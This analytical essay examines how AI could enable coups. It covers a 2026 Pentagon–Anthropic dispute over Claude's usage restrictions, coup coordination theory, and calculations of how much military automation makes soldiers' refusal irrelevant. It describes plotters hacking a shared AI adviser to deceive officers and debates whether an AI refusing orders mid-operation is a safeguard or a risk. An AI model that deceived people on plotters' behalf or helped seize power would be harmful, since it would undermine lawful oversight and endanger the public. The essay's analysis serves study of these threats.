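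In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he declared the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The department was using Claude in the Iran war, which had begun on February 28, when it ordered the removal.

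Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts have split on the company's challenges. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Anthropic therefore remains excluded from Pentagon systems for now.

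Both sides have a serious argument. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The appeals court's majority worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. After what Ukraine reportedly went through in 2022, a government can reasonably object to a company having that power. But an AI that can refuse a general's order is also the main protection Forethought proposes against a coup by generals or presidents, and the government has now treated one version of that protection as a security risk.

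A government can't rewrite contract terms on its own, which is why Forethought hoped they would be hard to remove. But the Pentagon could exclude the company and buy elsewhere instead. Similarly, in 2018 Google's employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which later led to the Maven Smart System. Google let its contract lapse, and Palantir took over much of the work. Buying from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends as a defense against hidden loyalties, also makes it easier to replace a supplier that objects.

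### When soldiers and officials refuse

Skeptics can answer that command gives little power if people do not obey. Yoon's soldiers held back, and so did some Soviet forces in August 1991. The Soviet defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, who together commanded nearly every armed person in the country, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the building where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed in three days.

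Officials and workers can also refuse, and they have longer to do it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that took power but became so unpopular throughout society that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one.

People cannot be relied on to refuse, however. In 1989, soldiers in Beijing obeyed orders to use force against protesters. People are also more willing to carry out orders that seem technical. Nobody is known to have refused to limit the speed of Ukraine's drones, although the limit made Russian drones harder to stop.

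### Coups as coordination

Whether soldiers refuse depends partly on what they expect other soldiers to do. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coup attempts in Ghana, develops this idea in his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarizes on AXRP. Few soldiers want to fight others from their own army, so most want to be on the winning side. Before a coup they obey the government, even if they dislike it, because they expect everyone else to. A coup succeeds when enough of them come to expect everyone to obey the plotters instead.

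A small calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose an officer believes that the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Ending up on the losing side would cost the officer *L*, and taking part in something wrong would cost *D*, in the same units. The officer does better by joining when

*p* > 1/2 + *D* ÷ (2*L*)

If *L* is 10 and *D* is 4, the officer joins once the chance of success seems higher than 70 percent, despite disliking the coup. If *D* is at least as large as *L*, the officer never joins. Most officers can also do nothing, which usually suits the plotters.

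Davidson argues that a tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the other nine-tenths don't know how many of them oppose the coup. This is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that the generals support them. The announcement becomes more believable when nobody contradicts it. Another common method is to call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait for someone to object.

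The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 fits the theory well. By the military's count, about 8,650 soldiers took part, or 1.5 percent of the armed forces, and they used fighter jets, helicopters and tanks. They seized the state broadcaster and made a presenter read their statement. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call from a phone and asked people to go into the streets. Everyone could now see that the government had not fallen, and most of the army stayed out or opposed the plotters.

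AI could make this kind of deception much easier. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all that the coup has broad support and is already over. Plotters who controlled the phone network could also have blocked Erdoğan's call. But once officers know that anyone can fake a general's voice, they may distrust every announcement, including the plotters'. Requiring commanders to confirm orders in person would make an army harder to mislead but slower to organize a defense.

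### How much automation makes refusal irrelevant

Automation goes further, because it replaces the people whose beliefs matter. Davidson points out that it need not replace all of them, because a plotter with the loyalty of 10 percent of a force wins if the other 90 percent does nothing in a crisis.

In practice some of the remaining people will fight back. Let *a* be the share of the force that consists of machines under the plotter's command. Among the human members, a share *c* follows the plotter, a share *s* actively resists and the rest stand aside. If the plotter needs to outnumber the resisters *k* to one, then

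*a* > (*ks* − *c*) ÷ (1 + *ks* − *c*)

Suppose a country has 50 million people and 300,000 soldiers and police, and that 5 percent of the humans follow the plotter and 15 percent resist. The formula then gives the second and third rows of the table. The last two rows use force ratios from the history of policing and occupation.

| What the plotter wants to do | Armed personnel or machines needed | Share of the force that must be machines |
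|---|---|---|
| Hold the main buildings, with no resistance | 15,000 | 0 percent |
| Match the resisters in number | 41,000 | 9 percent |
| Outnumber the resisters three to one | 96,000 | 29 percent |
| Police a quiet country | 120,000 | 37 percent |
| Suppress a nationwide revolt | 800,000 | Impossible, even at 100 percent |

In this example, refusal stops protecting the government once about a tenth to a third of the force is automated. The threshold depends heavily on how many people resist. If nobody follows the plotter and 30 percent resist, it rises to 23 percent if the plotter only has to match the resisters in number, and to 47 percent if the plotter has to outnumber them three to one.

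The machines' share of the national force can be misleading, because a coup happens mostly in the capital. If machines made up 5 percent of a country's force, but all 15,000 of them were stationed in a capital with a total force of 30,000, they would be half of the force there. A government worried about coups should therefore care more about where its autonomous weapons are, and who commands them, than about how many it has.

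The example also assumes that one machine can do everything one soldier does, but robots still cannot handle searches and arrests. The technicians who repair them can refuse orders too. Armed drones could hold off soldiers trying to retake a building, so the rows about outnumbering resisters could become realistic well before the row about policing.

After a successful coup, the new ruler still needs the people who stood aside to go back to work. Policing a quiet country takes much less automation if most police officers return to duty, as they often do once they think the outcome is settled. If officials stop working, as the Danish government did in 1943, a ruler with good AI could replace many of them with software. Davidson thinks this would remove the pressure that brought down the regime in Ghana. Tax assessments, permits and benefit payments are office work, so the ruler could automate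 sending tax bills years before automating the arrest of people who don't pay them.
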